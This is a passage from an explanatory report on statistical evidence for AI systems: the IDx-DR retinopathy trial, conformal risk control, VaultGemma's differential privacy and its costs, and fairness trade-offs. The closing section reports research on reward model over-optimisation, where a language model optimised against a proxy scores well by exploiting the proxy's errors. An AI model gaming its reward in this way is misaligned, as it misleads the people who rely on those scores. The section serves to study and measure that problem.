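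To find enough people with the disease, the practices sought out patients with high blood sugar for part of the trial, as the protocol allowed. The main analysis adjusted specificity for this. Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a software result and an expert grade.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Stated endpoint | 85% | 82.5% |
| Raw result | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
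| Result of the main analysis | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues wrote that the system "exceeded all pre-specified superiority endpoints". This is clearly right for specificity, since the whole interval lies above 82.5%. But the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%.

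The trial could still succeed because of how its statistical plan defined success. A *null hypothesis* is a claim that the data must rule out for a trial to succeed, and this trial had two, that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%. The figures of 85% and 82.5% were the *alternative hypotheses*, the sensitivity and specificity that the planners assumed when calculating how many participants to enrol. With 149 diseased participants, for example, a device with a true sensitivity of 85% would have about an 85% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis for sensitivity. Both intervals lie above the null values, so the trial succeeded by its own criteria.

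With 198 diseased participants, a device could rule out a true sensitivity of 75% by detecting 161, a measured sensitivity of 81%. To show with the same confidence that its true sensitivity exceeds 85%, it would have to detect 179, six more than IDx-DR did. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need about 2,000 diseased participants for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 85%. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, calls 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds", so the agency may have wanted the measured figures to reach them as well. An assessor who reads only the summary could easily mistake a measured sensitivity above 85% for proof that the true sensitivity is also above 85%.

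A 75% floor for sensitivity may have been high enough. In earlier studies that used the same disease scale, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. IDx-DR also missed mostly milder cases. It flagged 37 of the 38 participants whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. The FDA reasoned that the disease usually progresses slowly, so repeat tests would give further chances to find a missed case.

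A doctor with a positive result needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. In the trial, 73% of the flagged participants had it. That figure depends on how common the disease is, and about 24% of the participants had it, partly because of the extra recruitment. In a practice where 10% of patients have it, only about half of those flagged would have the disease, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

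### What fixing the endpoints prevents

If a maker can choose its threshold after seeing the results, it can pick whichever point on the curve looks best. It can also switch to an easier definition of the disease, or stop the trial at a lucky moment. IDx could do none of these. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept both the software and the results from the maker until the end, and nobody analysed the data early. The plan also required success on both sensitivity and specificity, so a device that flagged everyone could not pass on its perfect sensitivity alone. The trial left little room for the optimiser's curse, because it tested one version, once, on new patients.

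Endpoints fixed before a trial can still be the wrong ones, and other makers can copy them without asking whether they suit a different use. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software*, a study of a rival system, used the same endpoints, 85% and 82.5%. It reports 100% sensitivity for retinopathy that needs referral, but one experienced nurse took all the photographs. In a much larger English evaluation, MONA's sensitivity was 84.2%.

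### Patients without a result

The trial's main figures leave out 73 people who completed every procedure. Abràmoff and colleagues report that 40 of them had no complete expert grade and that the software rejected the images of the other 33. Ten of those 33 had the disease, and counting them as missed lowers the raw sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%. For the 40 without a complete grade, the researchers calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about every one. This gave a sensitivity of 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, still above 75%.

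Patients without a result were far more common at the German hospital. Poschkamp and colleagues compared IDx-DR with ophthalmologists' examinations of 1,716 patients, and the software gave no result for a third of them. Their figures imply that, of 313 patients with more than mild disease, IDx-DR flagged 165, cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. Its apparent performance depends heavily on how the analyst treats those 130 patients.

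| Treatment of patients without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90.2% | 83.0% |
| Count them as errors | 52.7% | 56.9% |
| Refer them all to a specialist | 94.2% | 56.9% |

Leaving out the patients who got no result is misleading because they are not a random sample. About 42% of the patients with more than mild disease got no result, compared with 31% of the others. The FDA's labelling tells clinics to retest or refer patients without a result, so the bottom row is the closest to correct use. Counted this way, poor images mainly take up specialists' time. IDx-DR would still spare the hospital 48% of its eye examinations, but only if the patients it referred attended. Another 75 patients in the study never had their specialist examination, for reasons that included early discharge and missed appointments.

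The hospital's procedure explains much of the difference from the trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients there, many of whom were probably also in the larger study. The staff used no eye drops and could not retake images that the software had rejected. Only 63% of patients got a result. In the American trial, 96% of participants with an expert grade got a result, but only 65% had completed the photographs at the first attempt. The trial tested the software together with repeated attempts and eye drops, so a clinic that omits them should not expect the same performance.

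Hunfeld and colleagues also found that older patients and those with narrow pupils were less likely to get a result. Patients who got one were 46 years old on average, compared with 61 for those with unusable images. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres got a result. The photographer's practice also mattered. One medical student's share of unusable image sets fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

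### Definitions and subgroups

Sensitivity also depends on the grading standard used to define disease. When Dutch researchers tested IDx-DR on patients with type 2 diabetes, its sensitivity was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. An endpoint of 85% is therefore hard to interpret unless the trial plan also names the standard, as the American trial's did.

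That trial found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but it could have detected only a large effect. About 28% of the analysed participants were Black. If the disease was equally common in every group, about 56 of them had it, which gives a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points for the test's sensitivity in Black participants.

A test on routine screening data can examine subgroups much more closely. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. Sensitivity for disease that needs referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. For the most advanced form, it was at least 95.8% in every system and varied little with ethnicity. False-alarm rates varied much more. The systems flagged between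 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy, and a single system's rate could differ by as much as 44 percentage points between subgroups.

England's screening programme expects human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Six of the eight systems met the sensitivity standard, but only one met both. Missing the specificity standard may be acceptable for the use Rudnicka and colleagues propose, in which software removes low-risk patients from the queue and people grade the rest. A false alarm would then take up a grader's time rather than lead to a hospital visit. The researchers also counted unreadable images as positive, as a screening service would.

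The researchers invited 25 companies, including Digital Diagnostics, which did not take part. They suspect that some companies stayed away for fear of poor results, so the eight may be better than the market as a whole. Published averages can also overstate performance. *From validation to public health impact*, an October 2026 review, cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%, but these figures exclude images too poor to grade.

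### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

IDx fixed its threshold first and then tested it. *Conformal risk control*, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, uses data to choose the threshold and guarantees a limit on the average error that results. To limit missed disease, a developer would proceed as follows:

1. Keep the trained model fixed and collect n new *calibration cases*, all of them people known to have the disease.
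2. Give each case a loss, here 1 if the test misses it and 0 if not. B is the largest possible loss, so B = 1.
3. Choose α, the highest acceptable average loss.
4. For each threshold, calculate R, the average loss on the calibration cases. Choose the least cautious threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold satisfies the condition, the developer uses the most cautious one. With 999 diseased cases and α = 5%, the left-hand side is the number of misses plus one, divided by 1,000. The developer can therefore raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms, as long as the test misses no more than 49 of the 999. The chance that the test misses the next diseased patient is then at most 5%.

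The extra 1 allows for that next patient. Suppose the developer also knew this patient's score and chose the least cautious threshold with at most 50 misses among all 1,000 people. If the new patient is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely, the chance that this patient is one of the misses is at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The actual rule allows at most 49 misses among the 999 known cases, so even if the new patient is also missed, the total is at most 50. The actual threshold is therefore at least as cautious as the imagined one. It catches everyone the imagined one would catch, so the 5% limit holds for it too.

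The argument makes no assumption about how the model works or how its scores are distributed. It generalises *conformal prediction*, an older method that outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control can also limit partial errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, and defined the loss as the share of the polyp left outside the outline. They set α at 10% and calibrated on 1,000 public images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss on the remaining images was 9.9%.

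### What the guarantee leaves open

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A developer has only one calibration set, so the true miss rate may be above or below 5%. With 999 cases and continuous scores, the chosen threshold's true miss rate will fall between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of calibrations and exceed 5% in almost half. A regulator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5% should allow only 38 misses rather than 49.

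The same distinction applies to the IDx-DR trial, which had 198 diseased cases. With α = 15%, which corresponds to 85% sensitivity, conformal risk control would allow up to 28 misses. IDx-DR missed 25. To demonstrate 85% sensitivity at the trial's own level of confidence, it could have missed no more than 19.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each patient or subgroup. Suppose that 90% of diseased patients have clear lenses and the test misses 2% of them, while the other 10% have cataracts and the test misses 32% of those. The average miss rate is exactly 5%. A developer can calibrate separately for people with cataracts, but with α = 5% this requires at least 19 diseased cases in the group. With fewer, no threshold satisfies the rule, and the test has to flag everyone in the group.

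The guarantee can also fail under distribution shift. If the same test moves to a clinic where half of the diseased patients have cataracts, the miss rate rises to 17%. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses importance weighting, which counts a calibration case more heavily if similar patients are more common in the new setting. Here, each case with cataracts would count for more and each case without them for less. But the developer has to know or estimate how the patients differ, and weighting can't represent a kind of patient missing from the calibration data.

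That 2026 paper also covers losses that can rise as a system becomes more cautious, such as a score that combines misses with false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues had proved that their rule can fail badly for such losses, but the 2026 paper gives usable limits when the calibration set is large compared with the number of settings being considered. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a way to improve any valid rule of this type, but it still assumes exchangeable data.

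### New cameras, updates and FDA guidance

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use with one camera. For a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye and captures less of the retina, the maker ran a new study at eight practices in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the maker again registered the endpoints in advance. But for a software update that the FDA cleared in June 2022, the maker reused the data from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives the results as 87.7% sensitivity and 90.1% specificity. Reusing the data costs less than running a new trial and allows a paired comparison with the old version. However, the maker had had the trial's results for about four years by then, so the data were no longer an unseen test.

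The firmest requirements on uncertainty date from 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR and created rules (reproduced by Innolitics) for all retinal diagnostic software. Makers must give a confidence interval for every performance measure, and must justify it if they treat several samples from one patient as independent. They must also measure how results vary between users and between cameras. For IDx-DR, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and the output was the same every time for 23 of them.

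In January 2025 FDA proposed broader advice for AI devices. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers design and maintenance after release, recommends what makers should submit, and includes an example of a *model card*, a short standard summary of a model. The document was still a non-binding draft in July 2026, and FDA lists finishing it among the lower-priority items on its guidance agenda.

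FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a maker can seek advance approval for future updates. The agency issued this advice on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. It is final, though also non-binding. The December 2024 version recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely effects, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time.

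A good plan would set the acceptable errors for an update before anyone builds it, just as the trial's protocol set them in advance for the original device. But the plan would cover only the maker's own changes, and results can also vary with the operator. At the German hospital, one nurse failed to obtain images from 3% of patients and another from 16%, using the same software.

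## VaultGemma: a proven privacy limit and its measured cost

The IDx-DR trial estimated both sides of a trade-off, sensitivity and specificity, by testing patients. With privacy, a developer can instead prove a limit on how much a model reveals about its training data, and only has to estimate how much the protection reduces the model's performance. Google did this for VaultGemma, a language model with one billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. At its release in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of training data can affect the trained model.

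A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from an enormous collection of text. Some of that text is personal, and a model can memorise passages and repeat them word for word. Deleting names gives limited protection. In the draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near and Darais (2023) cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that gender, birth date and zip code together single out 87% of Americans. Some developers apply differential privacy only when they adapt a finished model to new data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) point out in the technical report *VaultGemma* that this leaves the original training text unprotected.

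### What the guarantee means

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A training method M involves some randomness, so it could produce many different models from either dataset. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

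The *privacy parameter* ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. A second parameter, δ (delta), allows for a tiny probability that the limit fails. The definition also depends on what counts as a record, called the *unit of privacy*. For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2, δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words).

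Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Google used a particular sequence in training. Leaving δ aside, nothing the attacker learns from the model can multiply the odds by more than e², or about 7.4. An attacker who starts at 50% sure can reach at most about 88%, and one who starts at 1% can reach at most about 7%.

The guarantee also limits the accuracy of any statistical test the attacker could run, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains. The attacker's catch rate, the share of used sequences that the test flags, is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the attacker can catch at most about 7.4% of the sequences used. This limit holds for any attack, including ones not yet invented, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and background knowledge.

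The true risk may be much lower. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, warn that a single pair of ε and δ can suggest that accurate attacks are possible when they aren't. *Gaussian differential privacy*, a variant of the definition, describes the whole relationship between false alarms and catches. If a training method with VaultGemma's ε and δ satisfied this variant exactly, the highest possible catch rate at 1% false alarms would be about 2.3%, not 7.4%.

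VaultGemma's δ is slightly more than one divided by the number of training sequences, since its 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. Developers usually choose a much smaller δ, because a program that published one training sequence at random could meet a δ of this size. VaultGemma's training works differently from that program, adding noise at every step. The same noise satisfies many pairs of ε and δ, and a smaller δ would come with a larger ε.

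### How private training works

Google used *differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD), the standard algorithm for private training. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random batch, giving every sequence the same small chance of selection. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences, or one in 24,500.
2. For each sequence, calculate the *gradient*, the direction and size of the parameter changes that would best improve the model's predictions on that sequence.
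3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit, C, to length C. This is called *clipping*.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the total for every parameter. For VaultGemma, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 × C.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the model.
6. Add the step to a running account of the total privacy loss.

After clipping, one sequence can shift the total by at most C, which is about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. An attacker who saw that step and knew every other sequence in the batch would have a fair chance of noticing the shift. However, a sequence is used in only about four of the 100,000 steps on average, and much of the protection comes from the attacker not knowing which ones.

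The simplest way to calculate the total ε is to add up the ε of every step. For the total to stay within 2, each step could use only 0.00002. Google's accounting software instead tracks the probability of every possible size of privacy loss, which makes it possible to prove a much lower total for the same noise.

The noise affects all one billion parameters, so its overall length is about 19,000 × C. The 518,000 gradients can add up to at most 518,000 × C, and far less if they point in different directions. A larger batch strengthens the useful signal without adding noise, while a larger model increases the total noise. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how computing power, privacy and usefulness trade off in this kind of training. The main result, as Sinha and McKenna (2025) summarise it in Google's announcement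 of VaultGemma, is that a developer should train a much smaller model with much larger batches than it would without privacy. They also found that raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds data or computing power.

These *scaling laws* are formulas fitted to small training runs. They predict a large run's *loss*, its average error in predicting the next token, from the model's size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. For each combination of model size and noise ratio, the researchers tried seven learning rates to estimate the best one, then trained for five lengths of time and extended the resulting curve. The predicted loss for VaultGemma was within 1% of its actual loss.

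### What privacy cost on benchmarks

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of similar size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
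| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The loss varies greatly by benchmark. Random guessing scores about 33% on SIQA and 25% on HellaSwag. Measured from those baselines, VaultGemma scores about a fifth lower than Gemma 3 on SIQA and about 60% lower on HellaSwag. On TriviaQA, where guessing scores close to zero, it scores more than 70% lower.

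Google says the privacy guarantee sets VaultGemma back roughly five years, because it performs about as well as GPT-2. The two models are similar only on average, as VaultGemma scores 9 points lower than GPT-2 on HellaSwag and 5 points higher on TriviaQA. The report gives no error bars. ARC-Easy has 2,376 test questions, so each model's score on it has a standard error of about 1 point, and VaultGemma's 0.7-point lead over GPT-2 could easily be due to chance.

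The gap to Gemma 3 may also reflect differences unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older design. To isolate the effect of privacy, Google would have to retrain the same model on the same data without clipping or noise. Google also released VaultGemma at only one privacy level, ε = 2, so outsiders cannot calculate how much benchmark scores change as that level changes.

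A year later, an outside test found a cost that the standard benchmarks had not measured. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Another language model split the results into claims and checked each one against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of supported claims, with 95% confidence intervals.

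| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 on science | 39.1 (36.4 to 41.9) | 50.6 (47.4 to 53.7) | 39.3 (36.7 to 42.0) |
| 124 on AI | 43.1 (38.5 to 47.7) | 51.6 (46.4 to 56.7) | 27.7 (24.3 to 31.5) |

The science result is more surprising, because VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 even though VaultGemma's training data probably included those Wikipedia articles, which editors created after GPT-2's training. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about individual claims, so the percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the models.

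Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the errors occur because privately trained models spread their predictions over more possible next tokens, which makes a wrong token more likely. They found this spread when they adapted another model, GPT-J, to new articles. The privately trained versions often had a lower loss than the non-private version but produced fewer supported claims. Google's accurate forecast of VaultGemma's loss is therefore weak evidence about how truthful the model would be.

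In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts. These results suggest that private training loses rare facts first, but the thresholds don't carry over directly to VaultGemma, which learned some trivia at ε = 2 from a much larger dataset.

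### Repeated text and the wrong unit

To test for memorisation, Google gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether the model produced the next 50. Google found no matches, even when it allowed small differences, while every non-private Gemma model had a detectable rate of memorisation. With no matches in about a million samples, VaultGemma's true rate for text sampled in the same way is probably below three in a million.

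That sample mostly contained text unlikely to appear more than once. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, instead used about 14,500 sequences that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts at each, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%. Part of the difference may be due to size, because Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large and larger models memorise more. Google has not published the training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not check how often it contained these sequences.

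Their result is consistent with the guarantee, which counts each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate record. For five copies together, the limit on ε is 10 instead of 2. An attacker who starts out 50% sure could then become 99.995% sure, so the guarantee offers almost no protection in that case. Google's method could select the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Long documents are also a problem, because Google split them into several sequences, each protected separately.

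Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one sequence. This is a little too strong even for a single sequence, since ε = 2 allows a particular answer to become up to 7.4 times as likely. The published ε applies to one sequence, so a person whose address appears on 50 web pages gets far less protection. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that protecting each user would be better where a developer knows which data belong to whom. With web text this is often unclear. An email, for example, may reveal more about someone else than about its author.

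### Checking the proof with an audit

A proof of privacy covers a trained model only if the code implements the algorithm correctly. If a programmer forgets to clip some gradients or adds too little noise, the model may leak more than the stated limit. A *privacy audit* can reveal such a mistake by attacking the trained model and calculating the smallest ε that could explain the attack's success.

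Suppose an auditor writes 2,000 artificial sequences and puts a random half of them into the training data. After training, the attack flags 50 of the 1,000 used sequences and 10 of the 1,000 unused ones. The catch rate is five times the false-alarm rate, so the best estimate of the lower limit on ε is ln 5, or about 1.6. Allowing for sampling uncertainty in both rates, and assuming the results for different sequences are independent, the auditor can be 95% confident only that ε is at least 0.7. That result is compatible with a stated limit of 2.

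If the attack had flagged 200 of the used sequences, the lower limit on ε would be about 2.3 even after that allowance. The claim that ε is at most 2 would then be false, and the auditor would look for a fault in the code or the accounting. A low result is much less informative, because a better attack might have flagged more.

Google's report includes the memorisation test but no audit of this kind. Diwan and colleagues' test can't replace an audit, because it has no comparison group of similar sequences that Google definitely left out of the training data. A full audit requires the auditor to control what goes into that data, so outsiders can't run one on a finished model. A regulator that wants one would have to arrange it with the developer before training begins.

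### What NIST tells evaluators to check

NIST published the final version of its guidelines, SP 800-226, in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidelines arrange the checks an evaluator should make in a pyramid, in which each layer depends on the ones below it. The top covers ε and the unit of privacy, the middle covers the algorithm, its code and the system's security, and the bottom covers assumptions about who can access the data and how the organisation collects it. The table applies the main checks to VaultGemma.

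| What to check | VaultGemma |
|---|---|
| Size of ε | 2, above the cautious limit of 1 |
| Unit of privacy | A 1,024-token sequence, not a person or document |
| Code | Existing Google libraries for clipping, noise and accounting, but a new implementation of the random sampling |
| Steps outside private training | Google built the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, without differential privacy |
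| Security of the original text | Outside the guarantee, which a data breach would make worthless |

According to Near and Darais, experts broadly agree that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations use values up to 20, and experiments show that the higher ones don't always protect people in practice. A model with ε = 1 can be less private than one with ε = 2 if the first protects only single sentences and the second protects everything a person wrote. Evaluators should therefore compare ε only between guarantees that protect the same unit of data and have the same δ.

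NIST advises developers to use well-tested software instead of writing their own. VaultGemma's clipping and noise came from JAX-Privacy, an open library. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced version 1.0 of the library two months after the model. The sampling code is a good place for an evaluator to start, because it was new and the proof relies on random selection. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, recommends that a full privacy statement also cover any tuning of the training settings, since trial runs on private data can leak information too.

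NIST does not set a threshold for an acceptable ε. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that ε is hard to interpret because privacy risk depends on context, and that any rigorous alternative would face the same difficulty. An ε of 2 may be reasonable for public web pages but too high for medical records, where a wrong choice could also lead to fines.

### Noise and small groups

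Differential privacy can also affect fairness, because the same amount of noise matters more in a small group. If an agency publishes a population count with ε = 1, the usual noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. That is 7% of a group of 20 and a negligible share of a group of 20 million. In private training, a small group contributes fewer gradients, so the noise obscures more of its contribution. Clipping also removes more from unusual examples, because they have larger gradients.

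The effect depends on the data and the method. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) reproduces results from Pannekoek and Spigler, who trained neural networks on US census records to predict who has a high income. The gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people the model predicts to have a high income.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% ± 0.3 | 13.1 points |
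| Fair | 79.3% ± 3.5 | 5.7 points |
| Private (ε = 0.1) | 84.0% ± 0.1 | 13.6 points |
| Private and fair (ε = 0.1) | 83.0% ± 0.2 | 4.8 points |

Privacy alone hardly changed either measure. The private and fair model beats the fair-only model on accuracy, the gap and privacy, so on these figures the fair-only model is not on the trade-off frontier. Noise is unlikely to have improved the model that much. The fair-only model's accuracy was very unstable, and a more careful search would probably have found a better version.

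Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRPLAI*, measured accuracy, privacy and fairness together on five datasets so that decision-makers could choose a balance among them. On COMPAS, a set of US criminal records, the fairness gap fell from 24 points at ε = 0.1 to 7 points at ε = 10, where privacy is weaker. This fits the theory that the noise added for privacy hurts small groups. On the census income data, the gap stayed between 16 and 22 points, and on an HIV trial it rose and fell without a clear pattern. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) reviews this research and reports that the effect of noise on fairness shrinks with more data or weaker privacy, but remains noticeable in small or unbalanced datasets.

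The two experiments also differ widely in how much accuracy they lost to privacy. On the census income data at ε = 0.1, Sanchez and colleagues' private models were only 54% accurate, compared with 84% for Pannekoek and Spigler's. Predicting a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate. A frontier drawn from models this weak greatly exaggerates how much privacy reduces accuracy, so an assessor should first check that each private model beats a trivial guess.

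## A controlled experiment on optimising a language model against a proxy

Upstart's lenders eventually find out which borrowers repaid, and expert readers can check whether a patient has retinopathy, but a chatbot's developer has no comparable record to check answers against. People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so the developer trains a second model to predict their ratings and optimises the chatbot for the predicted rating. If the second model makes mistakes, strong optimisation can lead the chatbot to give answers that score well because of those mistakes.

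To measure this effect, researchers at OpenAI built an experiment in which a large AI model replaced the people. They defined its scores as the truth, so they could calculate the gap between the proxy and the truth at every stage.

### Reward models and the gold judge

A *reward model* reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. To train one, a developer collects comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual method assumes that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

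1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The reward model is a proxy, so it is subject to *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. *Over-optimisation* occurs when a developer optimises a model against the proxy so much that performance on the true aim stops improving or gets worse.

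*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early test with human judges. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, optimising some more strongly than others for a reward model's scores, and asked people to compare the results with existing summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

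A reward model can look reliable before anyone optimises against it. On summaries of news articles, the project's larger reward model agreed with people 66.5% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

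Collecting enough human ratings to trace the whole rise and fall would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model, as the true judge. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained much smaller proxies on 90% of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

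### Measuring optimisation pressure

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far an optimised model has moved from the model it started as. Each response's probability under the optimised model is divided by its probability under the starting model. The divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios over the optimised model's responses, in units called *nats*. If a model now gives only the responses that the proxy ranks in the top 1%, in the same proportions as before, each is 100 times as likely as it was, so the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

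The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-N*. The starting model writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence K has a formula. Let v be the share of the starting model's responses that score lower than a given response. For ordinary responses, v is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while for the best of N, values near 1 are more common by a factor of N × v^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

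K = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Choosing the best of four responses gives a divergence of 0.64 nats, the best of 64 gives 3.2, and the best of 8,192 gives 8.0. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula behind these figures gives an upper limit, because a model may write the same response several times. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no to a question, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many responses it writes.

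In *reinforcement learning*, the developer instead changes the model's parameters in many small steps that raise the proxy score. To keep the model near its starting point, developers usually subtract a *KL penalty*, which is the divergence multiplied by a weight β. Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare the two methods. A model can diverge a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, or change its behaviour substantially through a small, targeted change.

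### How the true score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the gold score for each method. With d = √K, the gain R over the starting model is

R = d(a − b × d) for best-of-N, and

R = d(a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b come from fitting the data and differ between the methods. Roughly, a reflects how fast the true score rises at first, and b reflects how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

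The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when K is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 responses. The gain disappears only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion responses. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times as large, and a long training run could reach that point.

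The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The exact shape of the reinforcement-learning curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well.

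Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the developer could optimise against them for longer. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, and did not give a better gold score at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might change this result.

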